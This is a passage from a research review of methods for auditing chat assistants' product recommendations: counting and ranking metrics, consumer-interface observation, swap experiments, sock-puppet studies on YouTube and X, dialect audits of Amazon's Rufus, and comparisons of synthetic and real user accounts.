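# Auditing the recommendations of generative assistants: which recommender-system methods still work

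## How recommender systems and chat assistants recommend, and what an audit measures

A recommender system is software that selects items from a known catalogue and ranks them for a particular user. Shops use such systems to arrange product pages, video sites to choose the next clip, and travel sites to sort flights. A chat assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini instead generates text with a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. The company adds hidden instructions, stored information about the user and tools for searching the web. People now ask assistants what to buy, which service to hire and which sources to read, and the assistants answer in sentences.

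For more than a decade, researchers have tested recommender systems from the outside for discrimination between users, favouritism towards certain sellers and bias towards already popular items. Those tests are based on how a recommender system produces its list. An assistant produces its advice differently, and following one request, "which cordless drill should I buy?", through both shows where the difference matters.

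### The drill question in a shop

Suppose a shopper types the question into the search box of a hardware shop's website. The shop's catalogue is a database with one record per product, listing its identifier, price, stock level, category and sales history. The software retrieves the records for all the cordless drills, say 180 of them, and scores each one, commonly by estimating how likely this shopper is to click on it or buy it. The estimate draws on the query's words, the product's record and the shopper's account history. If drill A scores 0.06 and drill B 0.04, drill A goes in the higher slot. The shop then logs which drills it displayed, in which slots, and which of them the shopper clicked.

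Search engines follow much the same steps, which AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, describes in *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines (AALLM)* (2024). The engine collects and indexes documents, scores each one for relevance to the query, and adjusts the order for the user's profile, search history, location and device. The ranking software learns from pairs of queries and documents, which people can label by hand or the engine can label automatically from clicks and time spent on a page. When the engine uses clicks as labels, drill A gets more clicks because it ranks higher, the next round of training raises its score, and the gap between A and B can widen though neither drill has changed.

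The order of results has influenced users' choices since the earliest commercial systems. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and later opened to other airlines' flights. Employees noticed that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best match for their query. A group at the company, working on what staff called "screen science", then picked sorting criteria that favored American's own flights. The airline's president defended the practice before Congress, saying it was the reason the company had built the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose their ordering criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

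### The same question in an assistant

When the shopper asks ChatGPT the question, the product adds other text to it before the model generates a response. Some of this text is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company writes and the user does not see. Some of it is about the user. OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail as possible material, depending on plan and region. If the shopper complained in an earlier chat about the concrete walls of a rented flat, that complaint may affect which drill ChatGPT recommends.

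The assistant may then search the web. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower queries after the first results. It can use stored details about the user when it rewrites the question. In OpenAI's example, a user who has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT searches for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The drill question might become a search for compact hammer drills that can handle concrete, and the shopper may never see that query.

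The search returns pages such as reviews, forum threads and manufacturers' sites. For shopping questions, ChatGPT also uses structured product data, such as prices and descriptions, from merchants and other third parties. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* also lists the company's safety standards and product policies, and the response that the model generates before it considers new search results. That response comes from model memory, meaning what the model learned in training, as opposed to what it finds by searching or what the product stores about a user. A drill that reviewers discussed widely before the training data ended can therefore enter the answer independently of today's search results.

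The model then generates its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It usually draws each piece at random from a set of likely candidates, weighted by probability, so the same question can lead to a different drill an hour later. The shopper might get three paragraphs that favour one drill, suggest a lighter one for occasional use and warn against a third, with product pictures beside them and a few links underneath. An auditor has to distinguish mentions, citations and recommendations, which a shop's list combines. The answer mentions every drill it names, including the one it warns against, and cites the sites it lists as sources, such as a review site among the links. It recommends only the drills it advises the shopper to choose.

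Recommendations also vary in how strongly they are worded. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers to the question of which phone has the best camera. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears above many search results, described one phone as "widely rated as the best overall camera phone". ChatGPT replied with "my pick right now is" and named another.

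### Testing a system from outside

An external audit is a test of a deployed system by outsiders who see only its inputs and outputs. The word comes from social science, and accountancy has little to do with it. In the 1970s, as Sandvig and colleagues recount, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés that differed only in a cue to race, such as the name Emily or Lakisha, and compared the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed to turn the method on internet platforms, and noted a change of target in doing so. A housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters much individually. An algorithm audit usually examines one company's system, and the company has every reason to resist. They set out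 five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm itself and examine it.
- In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask ordinary users what the platform showed them, or collect the users' queries and results, without touching the platform.
- In a scraping audit, a researcher's script sends repeated queries to the platform and records what comes back, without acting as a user would.
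- In a sock puppet audit, computer programs impersonate users, usually through false accounts, so that researchers can vary a trait and see what changes.
- In a crowdsourced audit, people take the place of the programs and carry out set tasks, for pay or, in the version the authors call collaborative, as volunteers.

The paper raises doubts about most of these designs. It considers reading code unlikely to work, because no engineer writes a line that orders the software to discriminate, and harmful behaviour may appear only when the code meets particular data. This is a bigger problem for a language model, whose behaviour depends largely on billions of learned numbers that no reader can interpret line by line. User surveys suffer from faulty recall and people's wish to look good, which in other fields has produced error rates as high as 50%; automatic capture of screens or pages would help.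 Without random assignment, neither surveys nor scraping can easily establish why one group saw something worse than another. Sock puppets give researchers that control and let them study matters that real people hesitate to disclose, such as HIV status or poverty. But they rely on deception, and the 2014 paper expected American computer-misuse law to rule them out in many important cases. It judged the crowdsourced design the most promising.

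All but the first of these designs have close counterparts in studies of assistants. Using a script to send questions through the API, the programming interface that lets developers pass text directly to a model, is similar to a scraping audit. A persona prompt, a text description of a user placed before a question ("I am a retired joiner on a small pension"), is the simplest form of sock puppet for auditing an assistant. In a field study, people ask the assistant questions from their own accounts and give researchers the answers. This combines the set tasks of the crowdsourced design with the real user histories of the noninvasive one.

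AI Forensics ran a large test of this kind on a chatbot's facts. Its software used an automated browser to enter questions about elections and politics on the public website of Microsoft Copilot, an assistant connected to web search. The software generated 11,164 prompts across five languages and five countries by filling 119 question templates with 512 names and topics, and it routed the traffic so that each question seemed to come from the right country. People then labelled the answers. An earlier investigation of the same chatbot, on the German and Swiss elections of 2023, had found factual errors in 30% of answers.

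Annotators can check an answer to an election question against the correct one. A question like "Which drill should I buy?" has no single right answer, so an audit of recommendations needs another standard. Researchers have developed three families of tools for this. Sock-puppet audits compare what the system shows to synthetic users who differ in a known way. Exposure-fairness measures compare the user attention an item receives from where and how the system shows it with the quality or relevance that is supposed to justify that attention. Popularity-bias measures test whether a system recommends already popular items more than a baseline would warrant.

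### What the tools take for granted

All three families took shape around systems like the shop's, and they share assumptions that the shop's pipeline satisfies almost without anyone noticing.

| Assumption | In the shop | In the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A known catalogue | The database holds every drill the shop could have shown | The answer can name any drill from model memory, a retrieved page or a merchant's data |
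| A visible ordered list | Drills fill numbered slots | Drills turn up in sentences that praise, compare or dismiss them |
| An account that carries personalisation | Clicks and purchases on the account shift the scores | Personal details come from old chats, files and the wording of the question itself |
| Answers that repeat | The same account and query soon bring back much the same list | A fresh session can bring a different choice of drills |
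| Items with fixed identities | Each drill has a product number | The answer may name a brand, a range, an exact model or a shortened title |
| Logged clicks that feed back into ranking | Today's clicks alter tomorrow's order | The shopper can take the advice and buy elsewhere without a click |

Each family of audit methods depends on several of these features. To calculate popularity bias, an auditor needs the catalogue, to know which obscure drills the system left out, and fixed product identities, to count how often each drill appears. The popularity figures often come from logged clicks or sales. Exposure measures need slots, because they assign each slot a typical amount of attention. They also need the catalogue, because the drills with the strongest case for more exposure are those that no shopper ever saw. A sock puppet works only if the account passes the synthetic user's traits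 on to the ranking. Its results also mean little unless the auditor can distinguish differences between two users from the variation one user would see by asking twice.

The columns differ partly in degree, because repeated measurements were always approximate, even before chat assistants. Sandvig and colleagues warned in 2014 that a platform that uses enough personal data may never generate the same page twice. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a survey also called *Auditing Algorithms*, list the changeability of algorithmically selected content among the main difficulties of studying it.

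ChatGPT does have something like a catalogue behind part of its answer. OpenAI announced in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that merchants could send their product data to ChatGPT directly. The Home Depot and Lowe's, two large American sellers of drills, had already joined, and products from shops on the Shopify platform flow in automatically. Outsiders cannot inspect the merged data, though, and the model can also draw on other sources.

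Product identities are also less fixed, since ChatGPT may generate simplified titles when merchants describe the same item differently, according to OpenAI. ChatGPT can show the stored material it used to personalise an answer, but OpenAI cautions that this display may omit some of the factors that shaped the answer. OpenAI's description of how ChatGPT selects products does not mention clicks, so an auditor lacks the feedback loop that explains much of a shop's ranking.

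### The scale of the advice

In the largest published measurement of ChatGPT use in 2025, cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, roughly 2% of conversations were requests for product and service recommendations. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) reports traffic of more than 2.5 billion messages a day in that period. If recommendation requests make up about the same share of messages as of conversations, that is some 50 million messages a day. By August 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

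*6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* (Southern, 2026) reports a newer, higher figure and adds that most responses named no brand. The two percentages do not show a trend, because the earlier one counts requests for recommendations and the later one counts signs of an intention to buy among members of a U.S. panel.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, and that the advertisements are most likely to appear with product questions, in 10 to 14% of sessions. OpenAI states that its product results are not advertisements and that it keeps the two separate. An outsider who wants to check whether the advertisements influence the product results is in much the same position as a travel agent using a SABRE terminal, but without the 1984 rule that entitled the agent to ask for the sorting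 criteria.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The designation requires OpenAI to give researchers access to data, undergo independent audits and deal with systemic risks, including risks to people who buy things online.

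## Three views on how to audit an assistant's recommendations

Suppose a small manufacturer of cordless drills suspects that ChatGPT never recommends its products. One auditor would ask for a drill recommendation hundreds of times and count how often each brand comes up. Another would recruit ChatGPT users, or open the website as a user would, and record what appears there. A third would give the assistant the manufacturer's product page twice, once with its own brand name and once with a famous one, and check whether the page's rank changes. Researchers have defended all three approaches, and much of their disagreement is about which question an audit should answer.

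### Adapting the metrics

On this view, an assistant is a recommender system with random output, and auditors already have most of the tools they need. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue this from a marketing perspective in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*. Shops, search engines and recommender systems all influence which options a buyer considers, and marketers have an established measure for each: a brand's share of the shelf, its position on a results page, and the precision of a ranked list. An assistant also narrows the buyer's options, but no category manager picks the brands and outsiders have no inventory to inspect. The researchers call the assistant's output a "generated set", a handful of brands that the model assembles in response to one request. Because the next request can produce a different set, they treat a recommendation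 as a probability distribution and estimate it by sampling.

They estimate two quantities. One is the recommendation probability, the share of reruns (the same question sent again in a fresh session) in which a brand appears among the first *k* recommendations. The other is mean reciprocal rank, which they take from research on search engines. A brand scores 1 in a rerun where it comes first, 1/2 where it comes second, 1/3 where it comes third, and 0 where it is absent. Over *n* reruns,

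MRR = (1/*n*) × (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ),

where *r* is the brand's position in each rerun and an absence contributes zero. A drill brand that comes first twice, third once and goes missing once in four reruns has a recommendation probability of 0.75 and a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.58. A rival that comes third every time has a higher recommendation probability, 1, and a lower mean reciprocal rank, 0.33.

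For both numbers, Malthouse and colleagues require the auditor to decide which brands compete before looking at any answers. An auditor who builds the list from the answers will leave out the brands that the assistant never recommends. The small drill maker would then be missing from the data, and no statistic computed on the remaining brands would reveal the omission.

*Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) comes from search marketing and reaches the same conclusion about sampling. A single query to a classical search engine often gave a fair snapshot of a brand's standing, and Google's reporting tool, Search Console, showed website owners which queries mattered. The companies behind assistants offered no equivalent when the paper was written, so outsiders have to build up the picture from repeated questions. The lead author is affiliated with a company, Aurora Intelligence,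 and the paper addresses firms that want to know how visible they are. Malthouse and colleagues also write largely for brand managers. Both therefore focus on how a given brand is doing, which is a narrower question than whether the assistant treats sellers fairly or advises buyers well.

The first of two studies in *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) moves closer to the fairness question. It carries over the idea of popularity bias from recommender systems and measures it as the slope of a fitted line relating how often an assistant mentions a brand to how popular the brand is. The popularity figures come from elsewhere, but the brands come from the assistants' own answers rather than an outside catalogue. The paper lists an independent inventory of market offers, matched for price and specification, as future work.

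Some recommender researchers think ranking scores still matter but are no longer enough. Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models*. A language model can invent a beach resort, for example, and ranking scores do not test whether a description is true. The researchers would also check whether the text is true, and would evaluate the story generated around each item as well as the items themselves.

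The metric-adapters concede that their test conditions are simpler than a shopper's. Malthouse and colleagues sent their questions through the API, with web search off and no user history, and they call for follow-up work in which consumers ask questions from their own accounts. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that an API may lack the hidden instructions of the consumer product. Malthouse and colleagues also told the models to return up to five brand names and nothing else. This gives every brand a clear rank, but shoppers don't ask that way or get lists of five names in reply, and the formulas don't reflect that difference.

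### Observing the deployed product

Another group of researchers starts from the fact that a shopper never deals with a bare model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Jennifer Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) list the "middle layers" between the model and the response: request routing, web page retrieval, rules about tools, personalisation, and processing of the text afterwards. An API call may skip some of these layers or pass through different versions of them. The researchers use "context validity" to mean whether a measurement taken in one setting holds in another. They argue that an API result describes only the API configuration until someone shows that it transfers. Their evidence concerns benchmark scores, but the argument is general.

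Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that auditors who want to know what shopping advice consumers receive should study the consumer interface, because consumers do not typically use an API to decide which phone to buy. They think this matters most when an audit is meant to supply legal evidence, since a consumer-protection case depends on what the company showed to consumers. They want audits to examine "systems in use" instead of isolated outputs. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, agree that the API is not what chatbot users encounter, and add that companies often update models silently, so a model can change while keeping its name.

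Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, go further. They argue that testing on the right website is not enough if the account has no history. They contrast offline evaluation, in which a system with no memory answers one question at a time, with field studies, which they call field evaluation. Their cautionary example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing explicit and harmful posts within hours of starting to interact with Twitter users in 2016. They also imagine an educational model that passes every offline test of safety for children but becomes unsafe as it accumulates memories of conversations with a child. They therefore recruited people to ask questions through their own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts.

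Both Wang papers, which share two senior authors, end with demands on the companies. Angelina Wang and colleagues ask them to share anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones with the same distribution, and to be open about how personalisation works. Jennifer Wang and colleagues want auditors to be able to intervene at particular layers. Otherwise, an auditor who notices a change in the answers cannot tell whether it comes from a new model, revised instructions or a change in the search component. In the European Union, the Commission's designation of ChatGPT gives researchers some legal leverage to make such requests, though a right to data is weaker than a right to switch components on and off.

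In its strict form, this view counts only what real users encounter, and few of the audits done in its name meet that standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used logged-out sessions, and Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned personalisation off, so both observed the real product as a new user would see it. Of these audits, only the one by Angelina Wang and colleagues drew on accounts with a history.

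Auditors who use the consumer interface have little control over how an answer is produced. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish which model answered them on the logged-out ChatGPT site, and they found differences between the interface and the API that they could not explain. Jennifer Wang and colleagues call interface audits "brittle and difficult to reproduce" and warn that terms of service may forbid automated browsing. They accept that API tests remain useful evidence about a model under controlled conditions. Kirgis and colleagues describe studies of the chat interface as difficult and costly. Angelina Wang and colleagues acknowledge that field studies still fall short of authentic use. In their study, participants pasted in questions that the researchers had written.

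### Experimenting

Monaco and colleagues open their second study with an objection to their first. They write that an audit cannot show whether an assistant prefers a brand "for its name or for its content". A drill may be popular because it is good, and an assistant that recommends it often may be giving sound advice. More reruns would measure the pattern more precisely, and real accounts would make the audit more realistic, but neither would show what causes the pattern.

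Monaco and colleagues propose a swap experiment, which changes one name or attribute and holds everything else fixed, following the logic of the older résumé tests. They keep the facts on a product page constant and change the names on it. Their criterion of fairness is "equal rank at equal content". If the page falls in rank when it carries an invented brand name, the product description cannot be the reason. They call this effect brand familiarity bias, the advantage that a brand in the model's memory holds over an unfamiliar one with the same content.

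The same reasoning applies to users. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, work on the feed of the social network X, and they state the problem formally. A platform responds to signals about who a user is, such as the age on a profile, and to what the user does. Write *s* for the signal, π for the user's policy (the rule by which the user reacts to each post) and *Y* for the outcome, say the share of political posts in the feed. An auditor who compares a real user of 55 with a real user of 25 estimates

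E[*Y* | *s*₁, π₁] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π₀],

in which age and behaviour change together, because people of different ages use the site differently. Morosini and colleagues want

Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π],

where the behaviour is the same on both sides and any difference comes from the signal. To get it, they let AI agents run the accounts. A written persona fixes how each agent behaves, and the researchers then vary the age, gender or location that the platform can detect. Carried over to an assistant, the design would have two accounts hold the same conversations in the same words, with one detail about the user changed.

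They need the agents to behave alike across copies of a persona and realistically enough to trigger personalisation, but not to imitate people faithfully. If the model behind the agents has a constant bias, it appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. This answers a common complaint about sock puppets, but only for the comparison between signals. They concede that the model's biases may still affect the overall level of what an account receives, that all their accounts were new, and that they tested one platform in an unusually political month.

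To gain control, Monaco and colleagues switched off web search in the swap study, which leaves out a step that often precedes a real recommendation. They also concede that their criterion is debatable, since established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers, and shoppers may expect an assistant to favour them. Swap experiments in general can show that a name can change a recommendation, but not how often it decides one in ordinary use.

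### Emphases more than camps

Few of these authors fit only one view. Monaco and colleagues count mentions in one study and swap names in the next. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues insist on auditing through the consumer interface, but they also repeat every question, as the metric-adapters advise. Angelina Wang and colleagues recruit real users partly so that other researchers can calibrate sock puppets against them. Morosini and colleagues run a controlled experiment on a live platform. Even the comparison by Jennifer Wang and colleagues is a kind of experiment, since it varies the route to the model.

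For the drill maker, the three approaches are complementary. Counting shows how often the brand comes up, observation shows whether customers would see it, and a swap shows whether the assistant recommends it less because it is little known. But auditors rarely have the budget or access for all three, and each approach relies on assumptions that proponents of the others question. These assumptions fall under seven points.

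**Synthetic or real users.** Angelina Wang et al. and Morosini et al. both accept synthetic users but hold them to different standards. Synthetic users meant to show what the public receives must resemble the public, and only data from real users can confirm that they do. In an experiment, synthetic users only need to behave identically. A persona prompt might therefore work well in a swap experiment but badly in a survey of what people see.

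**API or interface.** The metric-adapters chose the API because it is cheap and gives them control. Whether that choice undermines their results depends on how much the API's recommendations differ from the interface's, and how consistently. An auditor could correct for a constant difference, but not for one that varies by company, product and week.

None of these researchers would rely on a single answer, but they differ over what to repeat. Malthouse and colleagues rerun the same question in fresh sessions, which captures the randomness of the model. Angelina Wang and colleagues collect answers from many accounts, which also captures differences between users. For example, a brand might appear in nearly every rerun from an empty account but in few answers to people with long histories.

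The outside list of brands that Malthouse and colleagues call for is hard to obtain. They built theirs from market-research data on major brands and added brands that had turned up in trial runs with the models. A small drill maker could be missing from both sources, and an audit meant to catch omissions would then miss it.

**What exposure means in prose.** Malthouse and colleagues approximate exposure by rank, while Monaco and colleagues use mentions and citations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues look at wording, such as whether the assistant calls a product its own pick. A drill listed second and a drill the assistant names second as the one to avoid would have the same rank.

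**Which baseline defines popularity bias.** Monaco and colleagues measure a brand's popularity by how often people search for it on Google. Malthouse and colleagues measure it by salience, a brand-strength score from the research firm Kantar. They treat Google searches as a sign of "marketplace visibility", which they distinguish from popularity. An assistant that favoured heavily searched brands regardless of their salience would therefore be biased towards popular brands by the first definition but not the second.

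**How to tell bias from merit.** Monaco and colleagues equate merit with the content of the page. Malthouse and colleagues treat it more as fit, and test whether a brand appears when a buyer describes the needs the brand is meant to serve. The observers mostly record what the assistant recommends without judging whether the item deserved it. Even when two items have identical pages, people can dispute whether preferring the more familiar name is bias, because familiarity can itself be evidence of reliability, and a careful human adviser might give it some weight.

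## Whether a synthetic user can stand in for a real one

Auditors argued about synthetic users long before anyone audited a chat assistant. On video sites and social networks, a sock puppet has a profile and a click history, and an auditor can change one without changing the other. Much of what auditors learned on YouTube and X depends on this separation, but a person writing to an assistant supplies both kinds of information in the same sentence.

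### Puppets on YouTube

In a sock-puppet audit, the auditors create synthetic users, give each one a history, record what the system then recommends, and compare the records of different kinds of user. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 puppets to test whether YouTube sends people videos that match their politics, and whether it leads them towards more extreme ones.

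The researchers estimated each video's political slant by finding the Twitter users who had posted it and checking which well-known partisan figures those users followed. With *L* figures on the left and *R* on the right, the slant is (*R* − *L*)/(*R* + *L*), which runs from −1 to +1. They then trained each puppet, an automated browser, by having it watch 100 videos chosen at random from one of five bands between very left and very right, for 30 seconds each. After training, they recorded the puppet's YouTube homepage. They also started it on one of the training videos and had it follow the "up next" recommendation for up to 20 videos.

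The first homepage video was very left for 58.0% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Further along the trail, the average slant of the matching videos barely changed (from +0.77 to +0.79 on the far right), but the share of recommendations from channels already listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth.

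These figures apply to a viewer who has watched 100 political clips of one persuasion and accepts every suggestion. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, list such assumptions about behaviour among the method's limitations, along with the risk that a platform detects the puppets and treats them differently. Most platforms also forbid them. The puppets' design may also affect an audit's result. Haroon and colleagues saw signs of a right-wing bias in YouTube's algorithm. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots, each with its own new Google account and all registered as men between 30 and 40. The two audits differed in other ways too, so the puppets may not fully explain the conflicting results.

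Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, based their bots on recorded viewers instead of invented ones. From 15 months of desktop browsing records for a panel of 87,988 people in the United States, they extracted sequences of 120 YouTube videos that individual members had watched. For each of 125 people, 93 of them with far-right viewing habits, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. A control bot then watched the 60 videos that the person had actually watched next. The other three instead each followed a different rule, choosing the top "up next" video, a random video from the sidebar, or a random video from the homepage.

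The researchers subtracted the partisanship of each rule-following bot's videos from that of the control bot's. A positive difference means that the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied. The difference was positive under all three rules and grew with the amount of far-right material in the person's history. On this evidence, the recommender moderated what heavy partisans watched. A puppet like those Haroon and colleagues built, trained on the same history, would have recorded many far-right recommendations but would not have shown that the real viewer's next choices were even more partisan.

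In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to a centrist's videos. The sidebar lost its far-right slant within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 videos long or 120. The homepage took longer to change, and longer still after the 120-video history. How much training a bot needs therefore depends on which part of the product the auditor is studying.

Recorded histories are harder to replay in an assistant than on YouTube, where a video from 2022 plays the same way whatever YouTube suggests beside it. A shopper's message to an assistant often responds to its last answer. For example, a shopper choosing a drill might write "the second one, but lighter". On replay, the assistant may well list different drills, so the message could refer to the wrong one.

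### Changing the signal and keeping the behaviour

Both YouTube teams varied what the viewer watched, but neither tested how YouTube would treat viewers of different ages or sexes who behaved alike. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of age on TikTok, using paired accounts for a minor and an adult with the same interests. Over ten days and 7,095 videos, they found no sign that the formal advertisements shown to minors were matched to their interests. Promotional videos from influencers and brands were matched to minors' interests, five to eight times more strongly than formal advertisements were to adults' interests. The study used only three pairs of accounts.

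Morosini and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 14 personas that each had 80 accounts on X. They wrote the personas from US census data and a survey-based typology of political views. Agents running on GPT-4o decided whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. *AuditAgent* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to do the clicking, because scripted puppets behave very differently from real users.

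For each persona, 20 accounts displayed the persona's own details. The other 60 each changed one visible signal: 20 changed location (through the IP address), 20 age (through the declared birth date) and 20 gender (through the display name). The accounts browsed for 24 days from election day in November 2024, half the time in X's algorithmic feed and half in its chronological one, and logged over 200,000 exposures to posts. The outcome was the share of posts of a given kind, such as toxic ones, in the algorithmic feed minus their share in the chronological feed. The researchers estimated how much changing each signal affected this difference. The agents followed a fixed rule for how to behave, but their clicks could still differ. If X shows an older-looking account different posts, the agent reacts to those posts, and the estimate includes any effects of those reactions.

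Across all personas together, only two of 18 estimated effects were significant at the 5% level, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests. Separate estimates for each persona gave 26 significant effects out of 252, about twice what chance would produce, and for all six outcomes, joint tests rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect. The same change of signal made a type of content more common for some personas and less common for others, so the average effect was near zero. Morosini and colleagues call the persona-level results exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts. Even so, an auditor who builds one "typical" user and varies its age could easily miss an effect that other users experience, or mistake an effect specific to that kind of user for a general one.

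### When the wording is the signal

On X, a birth date reaches the platform by one route and a "like" by another, and the persona's description never reaches X at all. Morosini and colleagues write the platform as a function of two inputs, the signals *S* and the history *H*. For an assistant it helps to write the words of the current question, *w*, as a separate input:

answer ~ A(*S*, *H*, *w*).

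Here *S* would be things like the account's name and location, and *H* its earlier conversations. A different person would normally write a different *w*. If the auditor fixes *w* and changes *S*, the comparison isolates the effect of *S* but leaves out everything an assistant can infer from how people write. If *w* changes along with the user, the auditor again cannot separate the effect of signal from that of behaviour, which the design was meant to make possible.

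That inference affects answers. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models varied their answers with linguistic markers of identity, even for factual questions and even when users had not stated who they were. Medical advice and salary recommendations also varied.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. They took example questions that Amazon had published and used a rule-based program to rewrite each one in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors, which gave 720 prompts, and entered these by hand in the Amazon app.

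Rufus did worst when a question about a specific product lacked the verb "to be", as is common in African American and Singaporean English. Asked "this jacket machine washable?" on a jacket's page, it tended to search for other products, whereas it usually answered from the page when the question included "is". It got 25 of 36 questions without the verb wrong, compared with 6 of 108 otherwise identical questions that kept it. Typing errors widened the gap between dialects.

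So an auditor can use wording as the signal only if the differently worded questions make the same request. Harvey and colleagues examined tweets in African American English that earlier audits had paired with "standard" translations. The crowdworkers who wrote the translations had also made the tweets more formal and often removed the swearing, so an audit with those pairs measures the effect of politeness along with that of dialect. Harvey and colleagues also advise against using language models to write the dialect versions, because the models exaggerate dialect features. Their own program sometimes changed an Appalachian sentence so heavily that they discarded the result and generated another. They say their results support a claim of bias against text in a dialect, which is narrower than bias against the people who speak it.

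A test with equivalent questions also excludes, by design, differences in what real users ask. A retired joiner and a first-time buyer would probably differ in what they ask about drills, not only in dialect. One might ask about torque and the other about putting up a shelf, and the assistant would be right to treat them differently.

The older method works better for signals outside the question, such as saved memories. For *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), a study of how chatbots handle dead users' data, researchers seeded six accounts on ChatGPT and the companion app Replika with a fake name, age, country and hobbies, waited a day, and then asked their questions. An auditor could do the same before asking about drills. But the training can also give an account traits the auditor didn't intend. In the ChatGPT logs analysed in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), the system had made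 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates without being asked. It can store a stray phrase from the training chats as a trait, so two puppets that should differ only in age may end up differing in other ways. The choice of cue also affects the results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), different cues for the same group drew different responses, and the estimated gap between groups changed in size and even direction.

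### Eight hundred real accounts

Angelina Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of synthetic and real users of assistants. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a paid survey platform, in equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant asked the assistant 13 questions in fresh chats and copied the answers into a survey. Nine questions each asked for five recommendations, on haircuts, films, cuisines, dating apps, companies, restaurants, college majors, credit cards and Californian neighbourhoods. The other four came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics. The researchers then sent the same questions through the API to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no user information.

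When asked for companies the user might like, the stateless models named Tesla in 93% of answers and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in real users' accounts. Answers in real users' accounts varied more than the stateless models' answers on all nine recommendation questions.

The researchers also built three kinds of puppet, each of which placed some text about a user before the question:

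- The history puppet received a randomly chosen conversation of more than four turns from WildChat, a public collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT.
- The retrieval puppet received a WildChat conversation on a subject close to the question, from the 100 closest among 478,000.
- The profile puppet received a short description, such as a mayor who wants better public health services in the village, followed by five unrelated sentences of the type "I have eight grandchildren".

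Real users' answers varied more than those of the history and retrieval puppets, but the profile puppet's answers tended to vary the most. This may be because every line of the profile is a personal detail placed directly before the question, while a real account may hold few memories and none relevant to credit cards. The method for building profiles also allows contradictory details, such as a serving mayor who is retired.

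The field data have weaknesses. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, 800 finished; some were reluctant to log in to a chatbot and others gave up on slow responses. Of the 32 usable chat links checked, four contained earlier conversation, against the instructions. The survey also asked ChatGPT users to make sure that memory was on and invited them to fill in their standing instructions, which may have made their accounts more personalised than usual. The real answers came through the consumer interface, while the stateless ones came through the API. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that, for identical questions sent moments apart, the two routes shared only 12.0% of displayed source domains for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of Tesla's fall from 93% to 35% may therefore be unrelated to who was asking.

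### The same spread, different products

Angelina Wang and colleagues measured variety in three ways over 100 answers of five options each. They counted the distinct options, calculated how often the five most popular ones appeared, and computed the Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,
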